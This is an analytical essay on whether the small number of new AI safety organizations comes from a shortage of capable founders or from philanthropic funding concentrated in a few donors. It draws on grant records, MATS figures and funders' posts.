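# Concentrated philanthropic funding as an explanation for the small number of new AI safety organizations

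## How AI safety organizations get started, and why their small number is disputed

An AI safety organization is a group whose main purpose is to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some do technical research, such as testing whether a language model will deceive its users. Others study regulation and advise governments, or train newcomers to the field. Examples include Redwood Research, a lab that works on ways to control AI systems nobody can fully trust, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on the pace of AI progress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have safety teams, but the dispute over numbers concerns organizations separate from the companies that build the systems.

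Many people who fund, run or apply to AI safety organizations think there are too few of them, but they disagree about why. Some think few people have both a research vision and the ability to run an organization. Others blame philanthropic funding, citing dependence on one large funder and a few small ones, too few staff to evaluate proposals, or the funding shortage of 2022–2023. Knowing how a new organization gets started, and who can stop it along the way, helps in judging between these explanations.

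Most AI safety organizations depend on donations because they have little to sell. Preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who paid nothing toward it. Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), makes this point in *Project Tailwind*, its 2026 call for people to start new organizations. It wants founders who will pursue social good that markets do not provide. A company can also work on safety, but Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for applicants warns that a company's revenue will not necessarily track its effect on risk.

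When it launched in 2023, Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception, considered selling audits and tools for inspecting models. But it also worried that maximizing profit from them would create perverse incentives. Its founders wrote that, ideally, donors or public bodies would pay for everything.

Some people expect a real market for AI safety to develop. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares the field to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that lets other companies do business online with confidence. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, and that it had raised money from investors to build tools that monitor AI coding agents. It still expected philanthropy to support its governance work and some of its research. Unlike monitoring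 software, advice to lawmakers has few paying customers, so organizations that do only that kind of work have to find donors.

### From a plan to a funded organization

Apollo went through nearly all the usual steps. The first is to form a team and a plan, which only the founders decide on. Apollo started with an unusually large team, many of whom had already worked together, and a fairly concrete plan to detect deception by combining behavioral tests with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Other founders meet in training programs or in incubators, which help people find partners and work out an idea. Catalyze Impact ran an incubator in London in the winter of 2024–25 with eleven young organizations, some of which got their first money from its network of donors. The staff of these programs choose whom to admit, so they screen some founders before any funder reads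 a proposal.

The next step is a small grant or a fellowship (a temporary funded place on a research program), which lets the founders try the idea without another job. For years a common source of this funding was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had many donors and made mostly small grants to individuals and early projects. Its managers decided on the grants, and one of them explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that the fund relied largely on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organizations. The LTFF closed in August 2026. EA Funds, which housed it, opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place, with a full-time head and grants that are typically below $150,000. According to the new fund's launch post, a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs at all.

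Other funders serve this stage too. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of the field's funders, staff at the training organization BlueDot Impact award $20,000 to $200,000 to new projects and take about four weeks to decide. Manifund itself is a platform where applicants post proposals publicly. Donors can fund projects directly or give money to "regrantors", individuals who choose what to fund without a committee.

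Young projects often have no legal entity, which makes it hard for many donors to fund them. Fiscal sponsorship solves this by having an established charity host the project, receive its donations and take on much of its administration, usually for a fee. Supporters of Apollo Research gave to its sponsor, the research charity Rethink Priorities, which Apollo said would pass on the full amount. Rethink Priorities sponsored seven projects in 2023, including Apollo and Epoch, with five operations staff. The sponsor decides which projects it has room for, while the founders keep control over the work. Coefficient Giving will give an early exploratory grant to people with no legal entity, but for larger funding it expects them to have a sponsor or their own entity, or to be able to set one up quickly.

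A seed grant is the first substantial grant to a new organization and usually covers about a year of work. At Coefficient Giving, grantmakers investigate proposals and recommend which to fund. They find most grantees themselves, but occasionally issue requests for proposals (RFPs), which are public calls for applications on stated subjects. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the grantmaker first talks to the candidate and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they are interested, the grantmaker begins an investigation that typically lasts one to three months and takes around 20 hours of the candidate's time. Complex or multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. The grantmaker then makes the case for the grant to a manager and senior leadership, who approve or reject it.

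Coefficient Giving generally recommends grants to a body that holds the money instead of paying them itself. One such body is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which is the main source of the money Coefficient Giving directs. The funding body does its own legal checks and can refuse, but more than 99.5 percent of the grants that reached this stage have gone through, so in practice the grantmaker and whoever signs off make the decision. By September 2026, a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

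In June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a seed grant of $1,535,480 for Apollo's startup costs (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research*, 2023; Good Ventures, *Apollo Research*, 2023). Labels differ between funders and years. Under Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving would call a grant of that size "pre-seed" ($200,000 to $2 million for 9 to 18 months). It reserves "seed" for grants of $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months.

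The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) instead allocates money in rounds through several recommenders. Its main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. Each recommender assesses the applications and writes a utility function for how much good additional money would do at each project. The funder decides how much to defer to each recommender, and an algorithm uses these judgments to calculate proposed grants. In the 2024 round, the funder could still adjust the results at the end (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). SFF also has about 40 "speculators", each with a budget for faster grants between rounds. Receiving one of these grants guarantees the applicant a place in the next round.

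Two other funders are often mentioned. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, and it mostly looks for grantees itself. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, uses a method similar to SFF's but pools several funders, so an applicant can reach all of them with one form.

Founders with a seed grant can hire, but their budget limits how quickly. Apollo Research reported in its launch announcement that it had enough money to start and managers with time to take on more people, but was $1.4 million short for its first year, so money was what limited hiring. In its appeal for 2023, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo asked for about $600,000 and estimated that each new researcher would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including computing power and visa sponsorship. This is good evidence that donations limited the size of one new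 organization, but weaker evidence about whether they limit how many start, since Apollo had already started.

The last step repeats for as long as the organization depends on grants. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers commonly ask for updates every six months, and as a grant nears its end they investigate again, this time considering what the organization has done. Apollo passed this review too, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a follow-on grant of $2,178,700.

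### Hobbhahn's argument from rejected applicants

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, had just gone through the early steps of starting an organization when he published *There should be more AI safety orgs* in September 2023. He called the piece biased because someone who has recently started an organization obviously believes there was a gap to fill.

Hobbhahn's main evidence was the number of good people existing organizations turned away. Apollo was hiring at the time, and he thought its applicants alone could staff a handful of new organizations. He had also seen capable people fail to get into MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and into other courses meant to bring people into the field. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood were rejecting people he thought someone should clearly hire. He considered independent research a poor substitute because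 most people with families or established careers would not take the risk.

From this he guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places. He said he had no solid method and wished someone would estimate the ratio properly. Much of the range depends on who counts as suitable. The factor of 2 counts people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting a job, and the factor of 20 adds those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. Rejections also overstate the surplus, because a person who applies to five organizations can be counted five times.

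A larger difficulty is that Hobbhahn was counting potential employees. A strong engineer whom Apollo turns down may have no wish to start an organization and no idea what it should study. Hobbhahn was aware of this and described many people as "lurking", ready to join a new organization quickly if someone else committed to starting it, which suggests that people willing to make that commitment were scarce. But he also thought people could learn to lead research by trying, and that a new group could spend its first year repeating and extending other people's work while it developed an agenda.

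The comments under the post come closer to showing that potential founders are going unused. One commenter, a machine learning engineer who had led a team and done a year and a half of independent research, wanted to start an organization around his own ideas. He later added that the post had helped him find a good position, so the field gained an employee instead of a new organization. Another commenter hoped to open an interpretability lab, had friends ready to join, and had applied to several incubators and venture funds without success. A few comments cannot show whether a refusal was a mistake.

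Hobbhahn wanted funders to advertise a standard starter grant of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for groups of up to five to do research for about a year. A group of five would cost $0.5 million to $1.5 million, and Apollo had received roughly the top of that range. He was willing to accept that more than half of these groups might fail. He argued that most of their members would have had no other way to contribute, and that they could take what they had learned to another organization.

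Ajeya Cotra, who ran technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, replied that she would be excited to fund some new organizations, but that a reader who tried to start one would not necessarily find it easy to raise money from her. Part of the reason was that Open Philanthropy set a higher funding bar (the lowest expected value at which a funder will still make a grant) for someone starting an organization than for the same person seeking money for a PhD or a career change. Seed grants, especially to young and inexperienced founders, had often led to complications that grants for PhDs and career changes had not.

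As for how the field had ended up short of places, Hobbhahn offered four possible causes:

- Less money was available, for example because of the general downturn and the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a large donor.
- Funders had few good opportunities, because few organizations were clearly trying to reduce catastrophic risk and could also use a lot of money well.
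- Few people could start an organization, since that takes entrepreneurial skill as well as the technical ability to steer a research agenda.
- Earlier bets had made funders cautious. OpenAI had received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and then became one of the main developers of the technology that worries the field, and Redwood had grown quickly and then cut back.

He did not rank the causes, and thought they might combine to leave funders and founders each waiting for the other. Three of the causes clearly fit one side of the dispute. The lack of good opportunities fits both, because funders would see few promising proposals whether few capable founders existed or capable founders had given up on applying.

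### What would count against each explanation

Arguments about new AI safety organizations often conflate three questions, one of which is whether there are few of them. The answer depends on the comparison. Their number can look small compared with the number of applicants or the amount of unallocated funding, but reasonable compared with the number of people who have experience leading AI safety research.

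People also disagree about whether there should be more AI safety organizations. Hobbhahn thought there should be, because of the size of the task. He assumed that 100 to 500 people were working full-time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, compared with 130,000 on the Manhattan Project, and he doubted that existing organizations could grow fast enough alone. A commenter disagreed and wanted new teams to work under existing organizations, arguing that more independent groups would mean more leaks of dangerous information and more accidental help to AI developers. Another commenter had once preferred expanding existing organizations, but came to agree with Hobbhahn after talking to people who worked at a few of them. This commenter said that larger organizations are harder to manage and slower to change direction. Even Coefficient Giving advises would-be founders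 to talk first to people already working on their problem, and sometimes to propose a new team inside an existing organization.

Another question is what keeps the number of organizations small, and its answer does not depend on the answers to the other two. For example, someone can think that concentrated funding keeps new organizations from starting and approve of that.

The useful idea for this last question is a binding constraint: the input whose increase would raise output now, while more of any other input changes nothing until someone relaxes that one. Suppose a new organization needs a capable team, a grantmaker with time to assess it, and money for a seed grant. In a given year *T* teams are ready, grantmakers have time to assess and approve *G* of them, and the available money covers *M*. The number of organizations that start is then

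*N* = min(*T*, *G*, *M*).

If there are 8 teams, enough time for 15 organizations and enough money for 30, then 8 organizations start. Doubling the money would not change that number, but adding three teams would raise it to 11. The formula is probably too simple, because it treats the three numbers as independent. EA Funds argues that reliable early money makes more people willing to try founding an organization. If so, *T* depends partly on *M*.

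People in the field use the word "bottleneck" more loosely than this. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind with the claim that top talent is the bottleneck to progress. On the same day, it named its own staff's time as the main limit on its impact. Both claims can be true, since the first is about the whole field and the second is about a single funder. But *T* and *G* cannot both be the strict limit on new organizations unless they are equal.

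The founder-scarcity explanation is that few organizations start because few people are both able and willing to found and run them. On this view, *T* is the smallest number in the formula. Some capable people may be unwilling. Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field drives some founders away by giving them less status than researchers. The explanation would be wrong if capable teams regularly gave up because they couldn't get a grant or a reply from funders. A quick rise in the number of sound new organizations after money became easier to get would also be strong evidence against it.

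The funding explanation is the view that capable founders exist but the structure, staffing or amount of philanthropic funding stops them from starting organizations. It would be wrong if funders offered ample seed money with quick decisions and several places to apply, kept this up long enough for people to leave their jobs and respond, and still found few founders worth backing.

The three versions of the funding explanation need separate tests. If the limit is the amount of money, grantmakers should be turning away teams they would like to fund. If the limit is the number of grantmakers, as a Coefficient Giving grantmaker argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, money should sit unspent while proposals wait for review. If the problem is dependence on one large funder, some teams that funder rejects should do well when someone else backs them.

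## The case that founders are what is missing

People who think founders are scarce have to explain why a field with so many applicants has so few people willing to start something. Ryan Kidd, who helped build the MATS training program, tried to explain this in *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025). He warned readers that he was a founder arguing that founders deserve more respect, called many of his claims "hot takes", and said he would have liked to support them better.

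### Why Kidd thinks few people come forward

Kidd argues that people who worry about AI risk rarely want to start organizations. In his view, people who take AI catastrophe seriously tend to be skeptical, cautious and drawn to theory, while founders need to win over investors, launch unfinished products and live with a good chance of failure. He traces the mismatch to the field's roots in effective altruism, a movement focused on how to do the most good, and in the rationalist community, which cares about reasoning well. Most of the people who started those movements were academics or worked in technology without managing others. They admired original research more than raising money and running teams.

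Kidd thinks the rewards also draw people toward research, since researchers tend to get more status, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers than founders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring and training, similarly argues that the head of an AI safety organization often gets little that a technical researcher does not, whereas the head of a company or a political party gets money, status and visibility in return for the risk and responsibility.

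Pay is probably the easiest of these to change. Coefficient Giving tells applicants to its 2026 call for founders that they can pay themselves competitive salaries and worries about pay are usually solvable. But if low pay was keeping founders away, the apparent shortage of founders was partly due to a lack of money.

There is less evidence for the claim about temperament. The closest is in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews that MATS conducted in early 2024 with 31 researchers, leaders, funders and others. Several people at growing organizations said that those with more research vision seemed to have weaker collaborative skills, such as compromise. However, they were trying to hire managers to work under an existing leader, not to find founders. Selection could also produce this pattern. If people enter the field by being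 good at either research or management, it will exclude those who are good at neither, and the two skills will look negatively correlated within the field even if they are unrelated in the wider population.

Kidd's experience suggests that some capable people also never become founders because they never meet the right funders and advisers. He rejects the idea that great founders will succeed whatever happens, and says he would probably have found it hard to help MATS grow without the connections he made at a workshop that the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure held in the winter of 2021–22.

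### What the MATS figures measure

Kidd's numbers come from MATS. Applications from researchers who want to mentor are growing by a factor of 2.2 a year (he originally gave 1.5) and applications from prospective fellows by 1.8, while the number of researchers who end up working in the field is growing by only 1.25. He wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At the current rate it would grow about sixfold (1.25⁸ ≈ 6). Tenfold growth would require a factor of about 1.33 a year, and hundredfold growth about 1.78, which is close to the growth in fellow applications. Kidd concludes that training programs and founders are the main constraints.

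The figures show that people want to enter the field faster than it is absorbing them. More founders would help if their organizations hired these people. But more money for existing organizations or more senior staff to supervise newcomers could also help. Growth rates alone are not enough to tell which of these the field lacks.

Kidd gave figures in the comments that show the shortage of places more clearly. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3 percent in summer 2025, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 and 27 percent of those who applied for winter 2026. The mentor figures are more relevant because someone who can supervise a research project is closer to being able to found an organization than a newcomer. If many of the rejected mentors were capable, the field has more potential research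 leaders than it is using, which is evidence against a shortage of founders, but if few were, the rapid growth in applications does not mean much.

A commenter who had worked on grant selection for the LTFF thought the typical MATS participant had become worse over the last few cohorts, and that half of participants could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all improved, and suspected that the commenter was noticing a shift from theory toward experiments. They could both be right, because a program can get better at producing experimental researchers without producing more people who have their own view of what an organization should work on.

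The commenter agreed that many more people should start organizations but thought Kidd's reasons were weak. If the goal is just to employ more people, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can hire plenty. The commenter also pointed out that AI safety organizations don't have a market to correct them, so their leaders need to understand the problem well. Without that understanding, the commenter expected young founders mostly to end up selling training environments to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such startups from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. The commenter's claim about founder scarcity is narrower than Kidd's, namely that many people may be able to run an organization but fewer also know what it should do. I think this version is more plausible on its face.

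According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 10 percent of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organizations. That is a high share for a program that mainly trains researchers, and it is some evidence against the idea that research culture discourages people from founding. But MATS selects its fellows carefully, and the figure does not measure how many of the organizations survived or did useful work.

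Kidd also puts some of the blame on funders. He says grantmakers have held back the growth of young organizations, sometimes deliberately, and mentions an influential 2022 memo that warned that building a mass movement would dilute the field's quality. AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year. He accepts that holding an organization back is sometimes right, but thinks the general effect is to make founders doubt that funders will support ambitious plans. He names no organization that funders held back, so it is hard to know how common this was. Slower growth also reduces the number of organizations only if it discourages people from starting them.

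### When a funder went looking

A funder that has money and still cannot find anyone to give it to is better evidence of founder scarcity than application figures. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance and policy grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, described such a case in late 2024. People had complained that Good Ventures would not support AI policy groups on the American right. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy, but said his team regularly recommended such work to other donors, who had millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, available for it. After years of searching, the team had found only a few opportunities that passed its funding bar.

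This is fairly strong evidence, because money was available and the search was long. Its weakness is that the same team did the searching and the judging. One critic replied that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do good work in this area, partly because of choices by it and Good Ventures. The critic knew of one or two projects that had found funding elsewhere, and thought Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them. Muehlhauser invited the critic to send people to his team's request for proposals, and guessed that his team had not thought those projects were very good. Neither named the projects, so outsiders cannot check who was right.

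Evidence from right-of-center policy is also hard to generalize. A founder in this niche needs credibility with conservatives, serious concern about catastrophic AI risk and the ability to run an organization. A field that grew out of academia and the technology industry would probably have few such people even if it had plenty of founders for other work. Founders of interpretability labs can come from a much larger group, including researchers trained by MATS and similar programs.

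Muehlhauser later made a much broader claim in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. He wrote that perhaps most of the activities that would help the world handle advanced AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders do not receive promising applications. His examples include:

- software that makes it harder to steal an AI model;
- technology for checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty;
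- better systems for reporting AI incidents;
- policy work in important countries that the field has neglected.

Several of these projects need specialist knowledge, so it is plausible that few people have applied. But this is a list of gaps that one funder wants to fill, and a capable team planning another interpretability lab would not fill any of them. There could be too few founders for the projects on the list while good founders with other plans cannot get money.

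Muehlhauser proposes to address the shortage through active grantmaking, in which the funder decides what project should exist, finds someone to lead it and persuades them to take the money. He says his organization has done this several times with great success. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he calls founders "another bottleneck" for this kind of work, but adds that grantmakers can find more of them by spending more time searching. Much of the success so far has come from people outside his team's immediate networks.

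If capable people start organizations when a funder approaches them, more people are able to found one than the applications suggest. Some may never have considered it, or may not have known that anyone would fund it. Coefficient Giving thinks that many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects. They may lack willingness more than skill. Founders are scarce in this sense, but a funder with enough staff can reduce the scarcity.

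How scarce founders seem also depends on where the funder sets its bar. Suppose 20 teams apply and three pass. The funder will conclude that good founders are rare. If it lowered the bar so that eight passed, five more organizations could start from the same pool of applicants. Muehlhauser acknowledged that some existing grantees could spend more money in ways that do good overall, but not enough good to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said it expected to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. This may be the right policy, since a weak organization takes up money and staff that could do more elsewhere. But a funder with this policy can see few proposals above its bar even if more people could run a useful organization.

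### Redwood's first $20 million

Another argument for founder scarcity is that new AI safety groups have raised money more easily than other new charities. In an online debate about why Ambitious Impact, a charity incubator, had not done more for AI safety, one participant thought that new AI safety organizations had found support more easily over the previous few years than new organizations in global health or animal advocacy. The participant cited Redwood Research, which received more than $20 million in roughly its first two years.

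The grant records support the figure. In 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totaling $9,420,000 to Redwood, which it described as a new research institution. In 2022, it recommended another $10,700,000 over 18 months, bringing the total to $20.12 million, though around a third of Redwood's early funding went to Constellation, an office Redwood ran for people from several organizations.

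Redwood had almost no track record as an organization when the first money arrived, so Open Philanthropy was willing to take a large risk on a new group. But it already knew the people involved well, and one of its co-chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Founders whom the main funder trusted could therefore raise a lot of money, but the example doesn't show how an equally capable team without those connections would have done.

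It is also only one example. Comparing AI safety with global health would require knowing how many new groups in each field sought funding and how many got it, and the participant gave no such figures. The participant also conceded that the bar for funding might have risen since. If Hobbhahn was right that Redwood's later cutbacks made funders cautious, its early fundraising success may have made it harder for later groups to raise money.

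Critics of Redwood suggested in 2023 that some of its $20 million in funding might have done more good if funders had spread it across existing labs and a wider variety of new ones. The $20 million would have paid for about 13 seed grants the size of Apollo Research's, but the critics did not try to show that 13 good teams were available. Coefficient Giving does not seem to regret its choice, since in 2026 its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

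### What organizations say they lack

Another participant in the debate about Ambitious Impact doubted that more organizations would help, because a new technical group would compete with existing ones for the same research managers. MATS Research found support for part of this argument in late 2025, when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and learned that technical organizations were short of senior people who could supervise others. Even when an organization has money, each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops. Organizations therefore look for people who need very little supervision, and reject many promising candidates who need more.

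This helps explain how Hobbhahn could see so many good applicants while others complained of a talent shortage. It also matters for founding, because experienced researchers are the most likely to be able to lead a new lab. But when one of them leaves to start an organization, the old employer loses a supervisor, so the new organization may not increase the number of juniors the field can train.

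Hiring interviews are less useful for measuring the supply of founders, because an organization that already has a founder does not advertise for another. In the 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues divided people into "Connectors", who develop new research ideas, "Iterators", who run experiments quickly, and "Amplifiers", who manage people and projects. Most small labs had grown up around one Connector's vision and rarely wanted a second, but this low demand does not show that the field has enough founders. Many aspiring Connectors were still applying to MATS, and the interviewers suspected that a lot of them were too inexperienced to refine their ideas or lead others.

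The same interviews contain some evidence for the funding explanation. Organizations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money, and they strongly needed managers only as they approached 20 staff. The interviews took place soon after the funding shortage of 2022–2023, so this may have changed. Funders of independent researchers also said they saw plenty of talented applicants but preferred proposals in a few established research directions to speculative new agendas. That preference could make it harder for someone with an unusual idea to do the early work that might lead to a new organization.

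Leaders in the field have made the broader claim that talent, not funding, is the binding constraint. *Survey of AI safety leaders* (2026), which covers 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), lists this view as an area of broad agreement. It came from the organizers' summary of attendees' memos, not from a survey question, and "talent" could also mean engineers, managers or policy experts. One respondent specifically wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organizations. A critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they already shared similar views, and estimated that the attendees represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject.

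The shortage also varies between organizations. *AI safety is maturing* (2026), which draws on interviews and written answers from people at AI safety organizations, describes a lack of senior staff with operations and management experience from outside the field. But someone at a small, established research organization said this was not one of its main problems, and that it had recently filled a position through a referral. Most of the others also hired through personal connections. Organizations that recruit this way may run short of candidates even when many suitable people are outside their networks.

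*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that incubators and funders usually want founders to have some credibility in the field, which people mostly gain through research. A good organizer who has never been a researcher may therefore struggle to get started. The review found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders, only personal experience and reasoning from vague information. Its author had heard of a few organizations that spent a long time looking for a leader, and suspected that others hid the problem by having a researcher take over out of duty.

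The review also relied heavily on posts by Kidd, MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, so its sources are less independent of one another than they might seem. Incubators could provide better evidence because they meet many potential founders before the large funders do, but the author knew of no incubator that had published anything about a scarcity of promising founders.

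## The case that dependence on a few funders limits founding

A funder that turns down 17 of 20 teams will probably misjudge a few of them. In a field with many independent funders, those teams can apply elsewhere, and a good one will usually find somebody who likes its plan. People who blame concentration think AI safety mostly lacks this second chance. Their argument doesn't require a shortage of money, because even in a well-funded field a capable team can fail to start if the funder that controls most of the money rejects it.

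### How concentrated the money is

In 2022, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants worth more than $70 million, with a median of $239,000. The LTFF made 135 grants but spent only about $5 million on AI safety, and its median grant was $19,000. Open Philanthropy therefore provided about 93 percent of what the two spent together. It also supplied around 40 percent of the LTFF's budget, though the LTFF's managers chose their grants fairly independently.

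This comparison leaves out SFF and several smaller donors, so 93 percent is not Open Philanthropy's share of the whole field. For a founder, the difference in grant size probably matters more than the share. Apollo Research's seed grant of about $1.5 million was 40 times the LTFF's average grant in 2022 and equaled almost a third of the LTFF's AI safety spending that year, so the LTFF could not replace Open Philanthropy as the source of a team's first annual budget.

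Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, estimated in December 2024 that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, excluding money from governments and companies. He had recently served as a recommender for SFF. Organizations that could get Good Ventures' support often received about 80 percent of their money from it, which he called an extreme degree of centralization.

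Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, itself said in its October 2025 appeal, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy. It also estimated that donors gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 ($9 billion to $15 billion) as to AI safety in 2024, which implies that AI safety received roughly $450 million to $750 million.

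Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the field, gave a higher estimate in October 2026, putting the largest funder's share at about 71 percent. Her total combines past grants with projections, so the figure is not a share of spending in any one year. It also supports her own argument, reported by Fortune (2025), that much of the money behind groups favoring strict AI regulation comes from a small circle of donors. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. But Todd, who wants the field to grow, also thought one donor provided most of the money.

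Public records may make funding look somewhat more concentrated than it is. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, draws on public sources, so it will miss gifts that donors keep private. Such gifts can be large. In 2026, two anonymous donors together pledged at least $5 million to a single funding round.

Funding can also depend on one person even when many people evaluate applications. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve recommenders evaluated applications that year, all for a single funder, Jaan Tallinn. An applicant whom one recommender disliked could still impress another, but the round would have had no money if Tallinn had withdrawn.

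### When the largest funder says no

A funder's refusal matters more when other funders follow it instead of judging independently. Suppose each funder has a 50 percent chance of rejecting a good team by mistake. With one funder, half of good teams fail to start. With four funders judging independently, only about 6 percent do (0.5⁴). But if the other three all follow the first funder's refusal 80 percent of the time and judge independently otherwise, about 41 percent of good teams fail to start, which is not much better than with a single funder.

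There is some evidence that smaller funders did follow Open Philanthropy. In 2023, an LTFF manager, speaking only for himself, wrote that most other institutional funders lacked either the technical staff or the nerve to support projects that Open Philanthropy had not funded, especially in technical research. He thought they saved their money, took cues from Open Philanthropy or chose grants that seemed obviously safe. He named Manifund and Lightspeed Grants as exceptions, though he expected Lightspeed Grants to run only once. This is one insider's impression, but he was in a better position than most to see how other funders behaved.

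Deferring to a better-informed funder is often sensible. If a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy spent weeks investigating a team and declined to fund it, a donor with one free afternoon has good reason to be cautious. Deferring becomes a problem when the donor doesn't know why the grantmaker declined. The team may have been weak, but the grantmaker may also have had no time, or Open Philanthropy's main donor may have wanted to avoid the subject.

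The same LTFF manager said that even if donations to the fund doubled, it would probably prioritize additional independent researchers and its existing grantees over most new organizations. Another person in the discussion thought that only Open Philanthropy and SFF could fund organizations on a large scale. If Open Philanthropy rejected a team seeking $1 million in 2023, the team therefore had perhaps one other source for most of the money.

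Large funders never considered some founders at all. Todd thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss new organizations that needed less than $250,000, partly because its staff were stretched. A funder of its size also had less reason to look for small grants, since they can take as much work as large ones. Longview might have funded some of these founders, but it rarely considers grants below $200,000. Todd wanted smaller donors to find new organizations early, as angel investors do with startups, and then pass the promising ones on to Open Philanthropy.

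This plan would give more founders a first chance, but Open Philanthropy would still decide which of them could grow. A donor who funds a new founder can rely on the plan only if Open Philanthropy is willing to support the work later, and it had ruled out some kinds of work.

### Work the main donor will not fund

By Todd's account, in 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work:

- many right-leaning think tanks;
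- research on questions that would remain after alignment, such as whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally;
- organizations in the rationalist community;
- outreach to high school students.

He stressed that these were his own categories, not Good Ventures'. He also listed work that it was funding only partly or not at all for other reasons. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to seem to be under American influence. Most research on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner would think and act, fell below Open Philanthropy's funding bar.

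A founder in a category that Good Ventures has left could have an excellent team and plan and still get nothing from it, whereas a rejected agent foundations group had its proposal judged against others. Good Ventures is so large that its preferences determine the chances of funding for everyone in the category it left.

Todd guessed that organizations in the affected categories could reach only about 25 percent of the philanthropic money available to the field. He estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round he had worked on. SFF had planned to give out $5 million to $15 million and gave more than $19 million, but Todd thought this still left many gaps.

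Open Philanthropy's appeal to donors gives his estimate some support. Coefficient Giving believed it could usually point donors who asked for advice to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. This was a pitch, and it concerned the best available opportunities, not typical ones. But it suggests that Good Ventures and other donors had left some good opportunities unfunded.

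Concentration can hold up a founder even when the largest funder says yes. Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. This matters most in policy, where opponents look at who pays. A conservative group is more credible with conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. If a group will accept at most a share *c* of its budget from its main donor and has raised *A* dollars elsewhere, the most it can take from that donor is

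*A* × *c* / (1 − *c*).

If an organization limits Good Ventures to half of its funding, it can accept one dollar from Good Ventures for every dollar it raises elsewhere. A new group has raised nothing elsewhere, so a founder who followed the rule strictly could not accept a Good Ventures grant even if offered one. Founders can relax the rule for their first year, but in policy work, people may associate the organization with its first donor for much longer.

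Smaller funders have exclusions too, and these do more damage when there are few alternatives. In a 2026 conversation with Manifund co-founder Austin Chen, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and helped build SFF's allocation process, said that SFF had stopped its speculators from making fast grants to advocacy organizations. About 25 organizations had been expecting the money, and Habryka guessed that the change delayed between $3 million and $10 million in grants. He was planning a rival platform, so he had a reason to emphasize SFF's faults. The rule postponed decisions rather than refusing grants, but an advocacy group without reserves might not last until the next decision.

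Founders sometimes get around an exclusion. A Manifund regrantor paid for five weeks of work by Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness who would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. Long called this first small grant "absolutely clutch". A year later he founded Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral concern, one of the subjects on Todd's list. Eleos has raised more than $2 million from funders including Longview and Macroscopic Ventures, and it ran welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

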